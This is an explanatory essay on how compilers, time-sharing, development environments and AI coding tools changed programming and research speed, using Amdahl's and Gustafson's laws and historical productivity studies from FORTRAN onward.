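# How compilers, programming environments and open-source frameworks changed research speed, and what they imply for AI research assistants

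## Task speed, research speed and the share of work a tool touches

Since the 1950s, programming tools have taken over one part of writing software after another. FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957, let scientists write formulas instead of machine instructions. Later tools completed code as people typed it, let them search for answers to common problems and supplied ready-made parts for training neural networks. Around 2021, language models began suggesting the next few lines of code, and by 2026 they were carrying out tasks with many steps. Much of science depends on software, machine learning most of all, so these tools have also changed how researchers spend their time.

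A tool that makes programming several times faster may not make research several times faster, mostly because programming is only part of research. In a typical machine-learning project, someone chooses a question, reads what others have tried, writes code, debugs it, runs experiments, interprets the results, writes them up and answers reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research in much the same way, into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A coding tool may make debugging much faster without shortening a training run that occupies the laboratory's chips for two weeks.

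*Task speedup* is how many times faster a defined piece of work gets done with a tool than without it. If a script takes one hour instead of five, the task speedup is 5. *Research speed* is the rate at which a field or laboratory produces results that count as progress, which can differ from the rate at which it produces code, papers or experiments. *Pass-through* is the part of a task speedup that carries over to research speed. A *bottleneck* is a step that the tool does not speed up and that therefore limits the overall gain.

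### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic of bottlenecks comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that sequential work would limit the gains from wiring many processors together, the approach many engineers expected to bring the next large advances. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs were data-management "housekeeping", which seemed to have to run in sequence. A specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Even then, he concluded, housekeeping would limit the whole machine to five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors shared the rest.

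His paper contains no equations. The formula that now bears his name is:

speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

Suppose a hypothetical project takes 100 working days, 30 of them spent coding. A tool that makes coding 5 times faster cuts those 30 days to 6, so the project takes 76 days and is 1.32 times faster overall. Even if coding took no time at all, the other work would still take 70 days, so no coding tool could make the project more than 1.43 times faster. A tool that made coding 50 times faster would save only about five more days than the first tool.

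Increasing f speeds up the project more. If the fivefold tool also handled 30 days of reading, analysis and drafting, the project would take 52 days and run 1.92 times faster, well past the old ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) bases its model of AI research on a similar distinction. Its "efficiency" is the output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, which corresponds roughly to s, and its "capability" is the share of tasks AI can do, which corresponds to f.

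### Where the formula understates the gain

Amdahl's law compares two ways of doing the same project. People with a better tool rarely do the same project.

Gustafson made this objection in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). His group at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors. For programs whose sequential part took 0.4 to 0.8% of the time, Amdahl's formula allows speedups of roughly 110 to 200 on that machine, but Gustafson reported speedups above 1,000 on three physics simulations. His figures were higher because he held the running time fixed, let the problem grow, and asked how long a single processor would have needed for the enlarged problem. He did this because scientists who get a faster machine refine the grid or add time steps until the run again takes as long as they are willing to wait.

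The same reasoning gives a different result for the invented project. Suppose the team still works 100 days and codes for 30 of them, but now produces five times as much code. With the old tool, the project would have taken 220 days: 150 for coding and 70 for the other work. On this measure, the tool made the team 2.2 times faster, compared with 1.32 times under Amdahl's law.

METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, separates three quantities in a note on how people switch between tasks: the speedup on the tasks people did before they had the tool, the speedup on the tasks they choose once they have it, and the gain in the value of their work. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two speedups. These assumptions include that people divide their time to get the most value and judge correctly how much the tool helps with each task.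 In METR's example, an engineer writes documents and code changes, and AI makes the code changes five times faster. The speedup is 67% on the old mix of work and 200% on the new mix, while the value of the work rises by 124%.

Where the true figure falls depends on how well extra code can stand in for other work. A researcher with cheap code might run ten crude experiments where she would once have thought hard about which single one to run. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, models this with an *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative cost changes by one percent. At zero, extra code is worth nothing without more of everything else, and Kwa's formula reduces to Amdahl's. Applied to the invented project, it gives:

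| Elasticity of substitution | Gain when coding is 5 times faster | Ceiling, however fast coding becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 1.62 | none |

Amdahl's ceiling is therefore a property of work in which nothing can replace anything else. How far research resembles that is an empirical matter.

Some of the new work may be worth very little. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people take on only because AI has made them quick. One of the two began building personal apps once an AI coding tool could produce a working one in a single attempt. The tool cut months of work to minutes, but he had written almost no such software before, which suggests that he never valued it much. On tasks like this, the measured speedup can exceed the gain in value by any factor. Still, a task that nobody did before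 may be valuable, because people would have skipped it as long as it was worth less than the time it took. A replication worth ten days of a researcher's time isn't worth doing if it takes twenty days, but it is well worth doing if it takes one.

New people may also enter the field. If a biologist can train a model without first becoming a programmer, the field gains a project that would not be counted in a measure of how much existing projects sped up. Research speed can rise this way even if every established laboratory works at its old pace, though newcomers may repeat one another's work.

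### Where it overstates the gain

The work in the other 70 days can also take longer. If faster coding adds ten days of checking, the project takes 86 days and the speedup falls from 1.32 to 1.16. With 24 extra days, there is no speedup. Chan and colleagues expect this kind of added work because automated researchers would produce more experiments, code and decisions for somebody to review.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models this worry. It treats a job as many small decisions and assumes that the AI cannot guess what the person wants in a fixed fraction of them. The person has to specify those decisions, split up the job, check the output and correct mistakes, all of which take effort in proportion to the size of the job. Better AI lowers the human effort per decision, but a job twice as large still takes twice the effort. Liang concedes that this proportionality is an assumption.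 The assumption fails for checking wherever automatic tests or formal proofs can replace the person, though the person must still say what the result should be.

Waiting time is harder to reduce, because more code means more experiments queuing for the same machines. Kwa therefore distinguishes between the speedup in coding, the rise in a researcher's whole output, and the speed of AI research overall, which also depends on computing power. He borrows a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. In the table's most generous row, coding 5 times faster makes a researcher 1.62 times as productive, and research then goes 1.30 times faster if computing power stays the same. The exponents are uncertain, but the calculation shows how a large task speedup can shrink at each stage.

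### What researchers measure

Nobody observes research speed directly, so researchers measure substitutes. *Time per task* is the cleanest and the closest to the definition of task speedup, but it leaves out whether the task was worth doing and whether the result was equally good. It has also become harder to record. In a trial by METR (2026), developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, and then had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. Surveys can cover value as well as time. A METR (2026) questionnaire for technical workers did this, defining "value" as whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. But respondents have to estimate how they would have done without the tool, and their estimates can be badly wrong.

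*Code merged* into a shared codebase is easy to count, but Kwa notes that AI may use more lines for the same function and that people may merge code that contributes little. He still prefers the amount of code to the hourly coding speedup as a guide to a researcher's total output, because the amount also reflects how people reallocate their time. *Releases* leave out code that never reaches a user, but a release may contain one small fix or a year's work. *Papers* are closer to research, but counting them gives a minor variation the same weight as a discovery. A tool that makes papers easier to write can also raise the count without changing what anyone learns.

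Another measure for AI research is *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. This measures progress itself, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that analysts usually infer it as a remainder, the improvement in models that growth in training compute does not account for. That remainder includes the effects of better data as well as better ideas, along with any errors in the compute estimates. Some methods also pay off only in very large models, so a laboratory that keeps buying chips can appear to be getting more inventive. Even a real rise in efficiency may come from more staff or experiments rather than better tools.

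### How studies isolate the effect of a tool

Comparing people who use a tool with people who do not is a poor test of the tool, since keen or skilled programmers may adopt it first. A *randomized trial* avoids this problem by assigning the tool at random. In METR's trial, developers described each job in advance, and each job was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. With enough jobs, the two groups of jobs should be alike in everything except the tool, so a difference in average time is the tool's effect.

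A *natural experiment* relies on an event that researchers did not arrange. Suppose a company gives a coding assistant to one office in March and to another in September, for reasons unrelated to their work. Until September, the second office shows roughly what would have happened in the first without the assistant. The comparison depends on the assumption that the two offices would otherwise have changed in the same way. But it can cover years of releases or papers, whereas a trial usually covers tasks that take hours or days. Evidence about task speedup therefore tends to come from trials, and evidence about research speed from weaker designs.

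Both are open to *selection effects*, biases that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. As AI tools improved, METR found that some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Others withheld particular tasks, including one developer who avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand. Randomization cannot correct this, because the tasks that would benefit most from AI were never submitted, and METR concluded that its estimate probably understated the benefit. Randomizing by person instead of by task would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but it would make people even less willing to sign up.

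### Two readings of AI assistants

On one reading, AI assistants are the next in a line of tools that began with compilers. They make some steps much faster, so people write more software and make it more ambitious. Progress is then limited by other things, such as computing power, judgement about what to try, or review. If this is right, studies should find large speedups on individual tasks, smaller gains for whole projects, and still smaller gains in research speed.

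On the other reading, AI research assistants are a larger break from earlier tools, because a single system can write the code, read the literature, run the experiment and perhaps choose the next one. The share f would then keep growing, and each bottleneck might be removed in turn. In AI research, the tool is also the thing under study, so better models could help to build better models. In the extreme case, progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power from outside. Faster coding is consistent with both readings, so evidence for a break would have to come from the steps that earlier tools did not touch, and from research output that rises faster than the added people and chips can explain.

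## Compilers and high-level languages, 1952 to the 1980s

The compiler was the first tool to take over a large part of programming. It translates a program from a high-level language, which looks something like algebra or English, into instructions the machine can run. Builders and users of early compilers recorded some figures on time and cost, which give a rough idea of how much the savings in coding reduced the time and cost of the whole job.

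### What hand coding involved

In the early 1950s most programmers wrote the machine's own instructions, each of which did one small thing, such as adding the number in a certain storage cell to a running total. An assembly language let them write short names instead of numeric codes, but they still wrote roughly one line per instruction. John Backus, who led the IBM group that created FORTRAN, wrote in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that much of programmers' effort went into making up for what the machines lacked. Many computers had no built-in arithmetic for numbers with a movable decimal point (floating point), so programmers had to build it from simpler operations.

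Programmers saved some work by copying routines, such as one for sines, from one program into another. Each routine numbered its lines from zero, so whoever copied it had to add the right amount to every address inside it. Grace Hopper, who led a programming group for the UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, recalled in *Keynote Address* (Hopper, 1978) that programmers were bad at both copying and adding. A 4 would turn into a delta, or a B into a 13. Between October 1951 and May 1952 she wrote a program called A-0 that did both automatically. The programmer listed "call words", each naming a routine in a library, and the data each routine should use. A-0 then fetched the routines, adjusted their addresses and joined them end to end.

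Hopper called A-0 a compiler because it compiled pieces from a library. It could not translate a formula, and it made no real attempt to produce efficient code. Even so, she wrote in *The Education of a Computer* (1952) that "the programmer may return to being a mathematician", with no need to know the machine's instruction codes. The establishment, as she called it, told her that a computer could only do arithmetic and lacked the imagination to write programs. She replied that a person had already put the skill into the program that wrote other programs, and that a computer could do anything she could completely define.

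FORTRAN went much further, because it accepted formulas. Backus, Beeber and colleagues, in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957), gave this statement as their first example:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

It computes one solution of the quadratic equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0. The double asterisk means "to the power of", and SQRTF is a square-root routine. Someone coding the same formula by hand would have needed a sequence along these lines:

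1. Load B.
2. Divide by 2.
3. Store the result in a spare cell, T1.
4. Load A.
5. Multiply by C.
6. Store the result in another spare cell, T2.
7. Load T1.
8. Multiply by T1.
9. Subtract T2.
10. Jump to the square-root routine and return with the answer.
11. Subtract T1.
12. Divide by A.
13. Store the result in ROOT.

The programmer also had to choose the spare cells and make sure nothing else was using them. FORTRAN's compiler did all of this. It also computed B/2.0 only once, though it appears twice in the formula, and squared the number by multiplying instead of calling a slower routine for powers.

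A loop that works through a table of numbers has to find the storage address of each entry. The obvious method needs a multiplication every time, but a good hand coder would use a faster one, adding a fixed amount to the previous address. The compiler analysed each loop to see where it could do the same. It then simulated the program's flow with random numbers to estimate which parts would run most often. It used those estimates to assign the machine's three index registers, the special cells that held such addresses. Backus recalled that the efficiency of the resulting code startled programmers who studied it.

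### Why programmers doubted it in 1954

Backus argued for FORTRAN on grounds of cost. In 1954 the programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If the two costs were equal, programmers were half the total and debugging another eighth to a quarter, so programming and debugging could account for as much as three quarters of the cost of running a computer. Backus expected that share to grow as computers became cheaper.

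Programmers had good reasons to doubt that a machine could write efficient code. Existing "automatic programming" systems slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten, mostly because they spent their time in floating-point routines. Programmers had also struggled with loops and addresses themselves, and had concluded that efficient coding needed human ingenuity. Publicity made them more suspicious. Backus remembered "visionaries" who claimed that their systems had "almost human abilities" to understand what the user said and needed. He wrote that a closer look often showed such a system doing clerical work, inefficiently and with many exceptions to its rules.

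IBM's new computer, the 704, made the problem harder because its built-in floating-point arithmetic was about ten times faster than the routines used on older machines. Those slow routines had hidden the time that automatic systems wasted on other things, but on the 704 any waste would be noticeable. Backus thought users might well reject FORTRAN if its code for an ordinary scientific program ran only half as fast as the hand-written version. He therefore treated producing efficient code as the real challenge and designing the language as fairly easy.

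The FORTRAN group also made rash promises. In its 1954 report, it predicted that the system would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", and for more than two years it believed it was about six months from finishing. When Backus and two colleagues described their plans to customers who had ordered a 704, most were sceptical, especially about the efficiency of the compiled code.

### What the first users reported

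The compiler took two and a half years and 18 man-years of work, and contained about 25,000 instructions. IBM released it to the 704 sites in April 1957.

Backus and colleagues described one early FORTRAN job, but warned that a single case chosen by a system's developers is seldom a good measure of the system's usefulness. A programmer attended a one-day course and then wrote the job in four hours, using 47 statements. The 704 took six minutes to turn these into about 1,000 instructions. The first run gave wrong results, which the programmer traced to an error in one of his own statements. He rewrote it and got a correct program. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. By that estimate, and assuming eight-hour days, FORTRAN made the coding six times faster, or twice as fast if the day on the course is counted.

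The job produced about 21 instructions for each statement. This is close to the popular claim that FORTRAN cut the number of statements in a program by a factor of 20, but the case was unusually good. In the first batch of problems, the ratio ranged from about 4 to 20 and was highest for programs with long formulas or complicated loops. A year later, Backus put the average at 7 in *Automatic Programming* (1958). The ratio is also a poor guide to time saved. The 47-statement program was about 21 times shorter than its machine-code equivalent, but its author estimated that it was only six times quicker to write.

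The best cost data came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract. It had kept careful records of programming time and the machine time spent on debugging for many jobs in assembly language and many in FORTRAN. On average, a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN. Programs for the same job were about equally long either way, so a whole program also cost about a quarter as much to write and debug. The FORTRAN group had expected a slightly larger, fivefold reduction. Backus added that elapsed programming time had often fallen by a factor of ten.

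In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* (1978), Ryckman recalled productivity studies at one customer, General Motors Research, where he had supervised computer operations. Programming and coding in a high-level language took between a tenth and a fifth of the effort that assembly language had required, not counting the time people spent formulating and analysing the problem.

The compiler spread quickly. At General Motors Research, FORTRAN programs made up 40% of the load on the 704 within eight months. In April 1958 a survey of 26 sites with a 704 found that over half used FORTRAN for more than half their problems. By the autumn about 60 sites were equipped to run it, and FORTRAN was producing more than half the instructions for their machines. At a 1978 conference, the audience asked Backus why such a sceptical profession had accepted it so fast. He answered that the reason was mainly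 economic, according to the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*.

Nearly all of these numbers come from IBM, its subsidiary or its customers, and nobody assigned jobs to FORTRAN or assembly language at random. Sites probably used FORTRAN first for work full of formulas and loops, where it helped most, which would overstate the average saving. But many users were still learning the language and the compiler had errors, which would understate it. It is hard to say which effect was stronger. Still, the contract records and the General Motors studies both show large savings, and customers moved much of their work to FORTRAN even though they could have kept using assembly language.

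### From cheaper code to cheaper answers

Backus estimated that, with assembly language, programming and debugging usually made up between half and three quarters of the total cost of solving a problem. Amdahl's law, applied to money instead of time, then shows what a fourfold saving on that part does to the total:

| Share of cost in programming and debugging | Whole problem, if that share becomes 4 times cheaper | Limit, if that share becomes free |
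|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.6 times cheaper | 2 times cheaper |
| 3/4 | 2.3 times cheaper | 4 times cheaper |

For a problem that used to cost $1,000, half of it for programming and debugging, the compiler would cut that half to $125 and the total to $625. It did not reduce the other $500, which paid for running the finished program and any other expenses.

Ryckman reports that General Motors also calculated the overall cost of a typical programming assignment, counting people and computer time, and found that it had fallen by a factor of 2½ over a large set of programs. If coding effort fell by a factor of 5 to 10, the formula gives that overall reduction when coding made up between two thirds and three quarters of the original cost. That share is within Backus's range, but the comparison is rough because he and Ryckman did not count exactly the same costs.

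FORTRAN probably cut the time needed to get an answer by more than it cut the expense. Before FORTRAN, planning, writing and debugging usually took more than 90% of the time between starting on a problem and getting an answer, according to Backus and colleagues. If all of that work became ten times faster, the answer would arrive about 5.3 times sooner. This figure is optimistic because a compiler does not help people decide on the general plan, although Backus and colleagues thought this was often a small job compared with the coding.

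The compiler also introduced a delay. It produced about 100 instructions a minute, and in the first version a programmer who changed one statement had to recompile the whole program. At seven instructions per statement, a 400-statement program would take 28 minutes to recompile after each correction. Much of this time went into making the output efficient, sometimes for no benefit. *FORTRAN* (1964), by Backus and Heising, describes an early program that took 20 minutes to compile. The compiler spent 10 of those minutes working out how to use the index registers, which the program did not need. Ryckman recalled that compiling, testing and recompiling usually became too expensive for programs of more than 300 to 400 statements. FORTRAN II, released in 1958, largely removed this limit by letting programmers divide a program into parts and compile each separately.

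### Programs that people would not otherwise have written

Ryckman added that the savings meant less in practice than they seemed, because programs became larger and more complex until nobody could make a direct comparison. Gustafson later described the same effect with parallel computers. Ryckman estimated that the laboratory's computing load grew at least three times as fast as it would have if its programming staff had kept using assembly language. Part of the growth came from engineers and scientists, whom the laboratory now trained to write their own programs. Before FORTRAN it had relied on 15 to 20 full-time programmers. Backus and colleagues reported successful one- to three-day courses for non-programmers.

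In 1958 Backus made a stronger claim for research, that automatic programming would let researchers study processes they could not otherwise realise. Researchers were then using FORTRAN to write two early artificial intelligence programs. Herbert Gelernter and Nathaniel Rochester at IBM were working on one to prove theorems in geometry, and John McCarthy at MIT was working on one to play chess. Backus reported that some of the people who had used FORTRAN for this kind of work felt it would be "virtually impossible" if they also had to deal with the complexities of machine coding. He expected the geometry program to consist of 3,000 to 4,800 statements, which would become about 16,000 instructions.

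These users felt that their work would have been "virtually impossible" without FORTRAN, but nobody tested this. Backus's group had to write the compiler itself without FORTRAN, and its 25,000 instructions took 18 man-years. At that rate, the theorem prover's 16,000 instructions would take between 11 and 12 man-years. A company could pay for that if it wanted the result enough, as IBM did with the compiler, but two researchers with an uncertain idea would have had to spend about six years on it. If FORTRAN cut the work to a quarter, they could finish in about a year and a half. The comparison is crude, because a compiler and a theorem prover are different kinds of program, but it shows how a fourfold saving can decide whether a project happens.

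Amdahl's formula cannot measure this kind of gain, because without the tool there would have been no project to compare. Measuring it in full would require putting a value on the research itself, which neither Backus nor his users tried to do. Still, such gains suggest that the 1.6 to 2.3 in the table understates how much FORTRAN helped fields that needed long, experimental programs.

### Brooks on essence and accident

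By the 1980s most programmers worked in high-level languages, and the question was whether another tool could raise productivity as much as those languages had. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, predicted that no single development in the next ten years would by itself make programmers ten times more productive.

He divided the difficulties of software into two kinds, using Aristotle's terms. *Essential* difficulties belong to the thing being built: the data, the relations among them, the procedures, and the cases the program has to handle. *Accidental* difficulties come from the means of building it, such as awkward languages or long waits for the computer. In a payroll program, the tax rules are essential because the program has to follow them in any language. Keeping track of which storage cell holds an employee's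 salary is accidental.

Brooks considered high-level languages the most powerful improvement up to then, and wrote that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He cited no measurement. The figure is close to those reported for coding in the 1950s, about 4 at the Service Bureau Corporation and 5 to 10 at General Motors, but about twice the 2½ that General Motors found for total cost. If the fivefold gain does hold for the whole job, Amdahl's law implies that at least 80% of the work in machine code was accidental, because removing less could not have produced that gain.

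Brooks applied the same arithmetic to future tools. Eliminating all the remaining accidental work could bring a tenfold gain only if that work took up more than nine tenths of the total. He doubted that it did, because he thought that most of the time now went on specifying, designing and testing the concepts, and that the hard part was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". He expected little from artificial intelligence for the same reason, and quoted the software engineer David Parnas, who called automatic programming a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the programmer had before. The first FORTRAN compiler fits that description well, and people have since asked whether language models do too.

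The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the share of work that is essential, which Brooks stated as a belief without giving data. His own advice also suggests that essential and accidental difficulties are harder to separate than his argument requires. He recommended building quick prototypes because he held that clients cannot fully specify a modern software product until they have tried some versions of it. If he was right, a tool that speeds up prototyping also helps people decide what they want, which is essential work. The same applies to research, where a scientist often finds out what to ask by running a rough version of the experiment.

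Brad Cox, who helped create the Objective-C language, rejected Brooks's main conclusion and said so in a note introducing his reprint of Brooks's essay. In *What if there's a Silver Bullet... And the Competition Gets it First?*, he argued that software is strange because programmers build everything from first principles, so each program consists of parts that nobody has seen before. In his view, much of the complexity that Brooks called essential comes from this habit, and programmers could avoid it by assembling programs from standard components.

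Brooks agreed with more of this than Cox's dissent suggests. He wrote that the most radical solution was to buy software instead of building it, and he had proposed a marketplace for individual modules. He reasoned that if *n* users share a program, its developers are in effect *n* times more productive. Someone who uses a ready-made component avoids both the essential and the accidental work, because another person has already decided what it should do and tested it. That gain is limited by how often a suitable component exists, not by the nine-tenths argument. Research needs new software more often than payroll does.

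### Smaller gains after the first

Brooks expected later languages to bring smaller improvements than the first step up from machine code. Lutz Prechelt's *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (2000) gives some support for this. Prechelt compared 80 programs that 74 programmers had written to the same specification, for turning telephone numbers into words from a dictionary. Programmers using the scripting languages Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl took at most about half the time of those using C, C++ or Java, and their programs were about half the length. Differences between programmers using the same language tended to be larger than differences between languages.

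A factor of two is large for a single change of language, but well below what FORTRAN's first users reported. The evidence for it is also weak. The scripting programmers were volunteers who answered a public call and reported their own hours, while most of the others were students in an experiment. The volunteers may have been more skilled or keener on their language, and may have underestimated their hours. The task was also a small text-handling exercise, which suits scripting languages.

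Compilers can also save time by making the finished program run faster. In the late 1990s, the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting estimated the size of this gain. He assumed that switching on optimization in the best compilers made typical programs run about four times faster, and that researchers had been working on optimization for about 36 years. That is a doubling every 18 years, or about 4% a year. Hardware had improved by roughly 60% a year over the same period. Brooks's figure for hardware, a millionfold gain in performance for the price over 30 years, is similar at 58% a year. Proebsting suggested that researchers in his field might do better to work on programmers' productivity.

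Both of his inputs were round numbers, but the gap between 4% and 60% is so wide that a large error in either would not close it. The comparison leaves out why IBM put so much work into optimization. The FORTRAN compiler's output only had to come close enough to good hand-written code that programmers would give up coding by hand. Backus still believed in 1978 that failing at this would have seriously delayed the widespread use of languages like FORTRAN and the resulting savings in programmers' time.

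## Interactive programming, development environments and question-and-answer sites, 1960s to 2022

By the mid-1960s a programmer could write a formula and let a compiler produce the machine code, but still had to wait to find out whether a program worked and look up how to do anything unfamiliar. Interactive computers and development environments mostly shortened the wait, while search engines and question-and-answer sites mostly made looking things up faster.

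### Waiting for the computer

Most computer centres of the time used *batch processing*. A programmer handed in a program, the operators ran it in turn, and the results came back hours later, so a trivial mistake could delay the work by half a day. *Time-sharing* gave each programmer a teletype, a kind of typewriter connected to the computer. The computer ran each active program for a fraction of a second, then moved to the next, so quickly that every user seemed to have the machine to themselves. If a user stopped to think, the computer skipped their program instead of waiting.

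Time-sharing needed more hardware and more elaborate software, and critics doubted that it was worth the money. Many also expected programmers to become lazy and careless once they could run a program whenever they liked. Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966) tested these objections in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*. They knew of no earlier study that had measured programmers' performance on standard tasks under controlled conditions. They worked at the System Development Corporation in California, which had its own time-sharing system. A journal published their results for a wider audience in 1968.

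In their main experiment, Sackman and colleagues had 12 programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each write and debug two programs. The "Algebra" program had to read equations from the teletype, compute their values and catch typing errors. The "Maze" program had to find the only path through a 20-by-20 grid. The researchers divided the programmers at random into two groups of six. One group debugged Algebra online, with free use of the time-sharing system, and Maze offline, while the other group did the reverse. To debug offline, a programmer wrote instructions for a member of staff, who ran the program and returned the results after two hours. This wait was much shorter than in most real batch systems, but most of the programmers still complained about it. Everyone wrote the code away from the computer, so the experiment compared only debugging.

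In a smaller experiment, nine trainees worked on two easier problems. In the slower condition, they had to log out after every run and wait, usually a few minutes, for a free teletype.

| Group and task | Average debugging hours, online or interactive | Average debugging hours, offline or non-interactive | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, Algebra | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 |
| Experienced, Maze | 4.0 | 12.3 | 3.1 |
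| Trainees, sorting numbers | 0.7 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Trainees, cube puzzle | 9.2 | 13.6 | 1.5 |

Online access did better on all four tasks, but the experienced programmers' hours include time spent waiting for results. Eight two-hour waits would explain the whole difference on Algebra, and four would explain nearly all of it on Maze. A programmer with other work to do would not have lost all those hours. METR's trial of AI agents had a similar problem with how to count time sixty years later.

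The offline average for Algebra also depends heavily on one programmer, who took 170 hours to debug it. Without him, the offline average would have been about 26 hours, less than the online average. Sackman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the raw hours of the experienced group. The difference became significant, at the 2.5% level, only after they transformed the numbers to reduce the influence of extreme values and adjusted for each person's coding speed.

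In *Programmer Variability* (1981), Dickey reexamined the original data and found that the groups were poorly matched. Three of the twelve programmers had used machine language, and one group had 4.6 times as much experience of time-sharing as the other. He reanalysed the eight programmers he considered comparable, all of whom wrote in the same high-level language. They debugged 2.53 times faster with time-sharing, mainly because the other condition imposed a two-hour wait. The computer scientist Lampson had objected earlier, in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, that the investigators did not consider what their numbers meant. The 2.53 figure illustrates the problem, since it depended mainly on how long a wait the investigators imposed.

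The trainees' results suggest that interactive computing did more than remove the wait, because their advantage was larger than the few minutes they usually spent waiting for a teletype. Sackman and colleagues proposed that a programmer with constant access does not have to "warm up" and recall the details of the problem after every interruption. That is plausible, but with nine people the difference in hours was significant only at the 13% level, so chance could easily have produced it.

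Quick access may also have changed how people debugged. The experienced programmers used about 40% more processor time online for Algebra and 20% more for Maze. Sackman and colleagues suggested that they were deliberately using machine time for trial and error to save their own time. But the trainees used less processor time online, and the difference among the experienced programmers was not statistically significant, so the experiments do not establish whether quick access changed debugging in this way.

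The gain for the whole job was smaller than for debugging. If debugging took half the time needed to write a program, making it 2.53 times faster would make the whole job 1.43 times faster. Time-sharing may still have mattered more to researchers than this suggests, because a scientist who sees a result at once can decide what to try next while the problem is fresh. Neither experiment tested this, since both measured how long people took to finish a program that somebody else had specified.

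### Differences between programmers

Sackman and colleagues thought the differences between programmers were perhaps more important than the effect of the tool. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the Algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. They wrote that companies could save vast sums by weeding out poor performers. Dickey traced how this ratio spread. A panellist quoted it at a NATO conference on software engineering in 1968, the trade press repeated it, and writers of programming books copied it for years.

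The slowest programmer in the 28 to 1 comparison wrote in machine language and debugged offline, while the fastest wrote in a high-level language and debugged online, so part of the ratio is the effect of the compiler and of time-sharing. Dickey concluded that differences between the programmers accounted for a range of only 5 to 1. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, kept more of the data and got larger ratios. The largest was 14 to 1 when he separated online from offline work, and 9.5 to 1 when he also left out the machine-language programmers.

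Prechelt's more basic objection was to comparing the best person with the worst. The more people a study includes, the more likely it is to contain someone extremely slow, so the ratio tends to grow with sample size. He assembled work times from 61 tasks in controlled software experiments, with 614 participants. The typical member of the slower half usually took about twice as long as the typical member of the faster half. Between the slowest and fastest quarters, the ratio was usually 2 or 3 to 1. Many of the participants were students with similar training, so differences in industry may be larger. But a field study of 166 professional developers in 35 organisations had also found a ratio of 1.9 to 1 between the halves.

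A factor of two is still larger than the effect of most tools. Prechelt found that differences between people were much larger than typical differences between experimental conditions, which makes tools hard to evaluate. In his data, the standard deviation of work time was typically about half the average. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that gives a tool to one of two groups would need about 100 people in each group to reliably detect a 20% saving in work time, and more than 1,000 in each to detect a 6% saving. Testing every person under both conditions reduces these numbers, but people then have to do two different tasks, or the same task twice. Sackman and colleagues had six people in each group. Experiments of that size can detect only very large effects, and even those results can depend on who happens to be in which group.

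### What a development environment does

An *integrated development environment*, or IDE, combines an editor and several other tools in one program. When the programmer types the name of an object, *completion* lists the operations the object supports. *Navigation* jumps from a use of a function to its definition. *Refactoring* changes the structure of code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a function everywhere it appears. A *debugger* stops a running program at a chosen line so the programmer can inspect the values of its variables.

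Many IDEs also check *types* as the programmer writes. A type is a kind of value, such as a number, a piece of text or a network address. In a *statically typed* language, such as Java, types are fixed before the program runs, so if the programmer passes text to a function that needs a network address, the IDE can underline the mistake immediately. In a *dynamically typed* language, such as Python or Groovy, the programmer may discover the same mistake only when the program reaches that line, which in machine learning could be hours into an experiment.

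Petersen, Hanenberg and Robbes (2014), in *An Empirical Comparison of Static and Dynamic Type Systems on API Usage*, tested whether static types still help when programmers have an IDE. They gave 23 students two small tasks with an unfamiliar API, the set of functions and objects that a piece of software offers to other programs. The longer task from their earlier work needed no more than about 15 lines of code and no loops or conditions. Each student used the Eclipse IDE and did both tasks in Java and in Groovy, in an order that varied between two groups.

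| Task | Median minutes, Java | Median minutes, Groovy | 95% confidence interval for average minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 36 | 16 to 29 |
| 2 | 11 | 23 | 9 to 17 |

All 23 students were faster with Java on task 1, and 21 of them were faster with it on task 2, probably because they spent less time exploring. To set up a network connection, for example, a student had to create an event handler, a server object and a formatter, each of which needed other objects. In Java, each function's declaration specified the kinds of object it required. In Groovy, the students could rely only on parameter names and the documentation, and they switched between files and searched the code more often.

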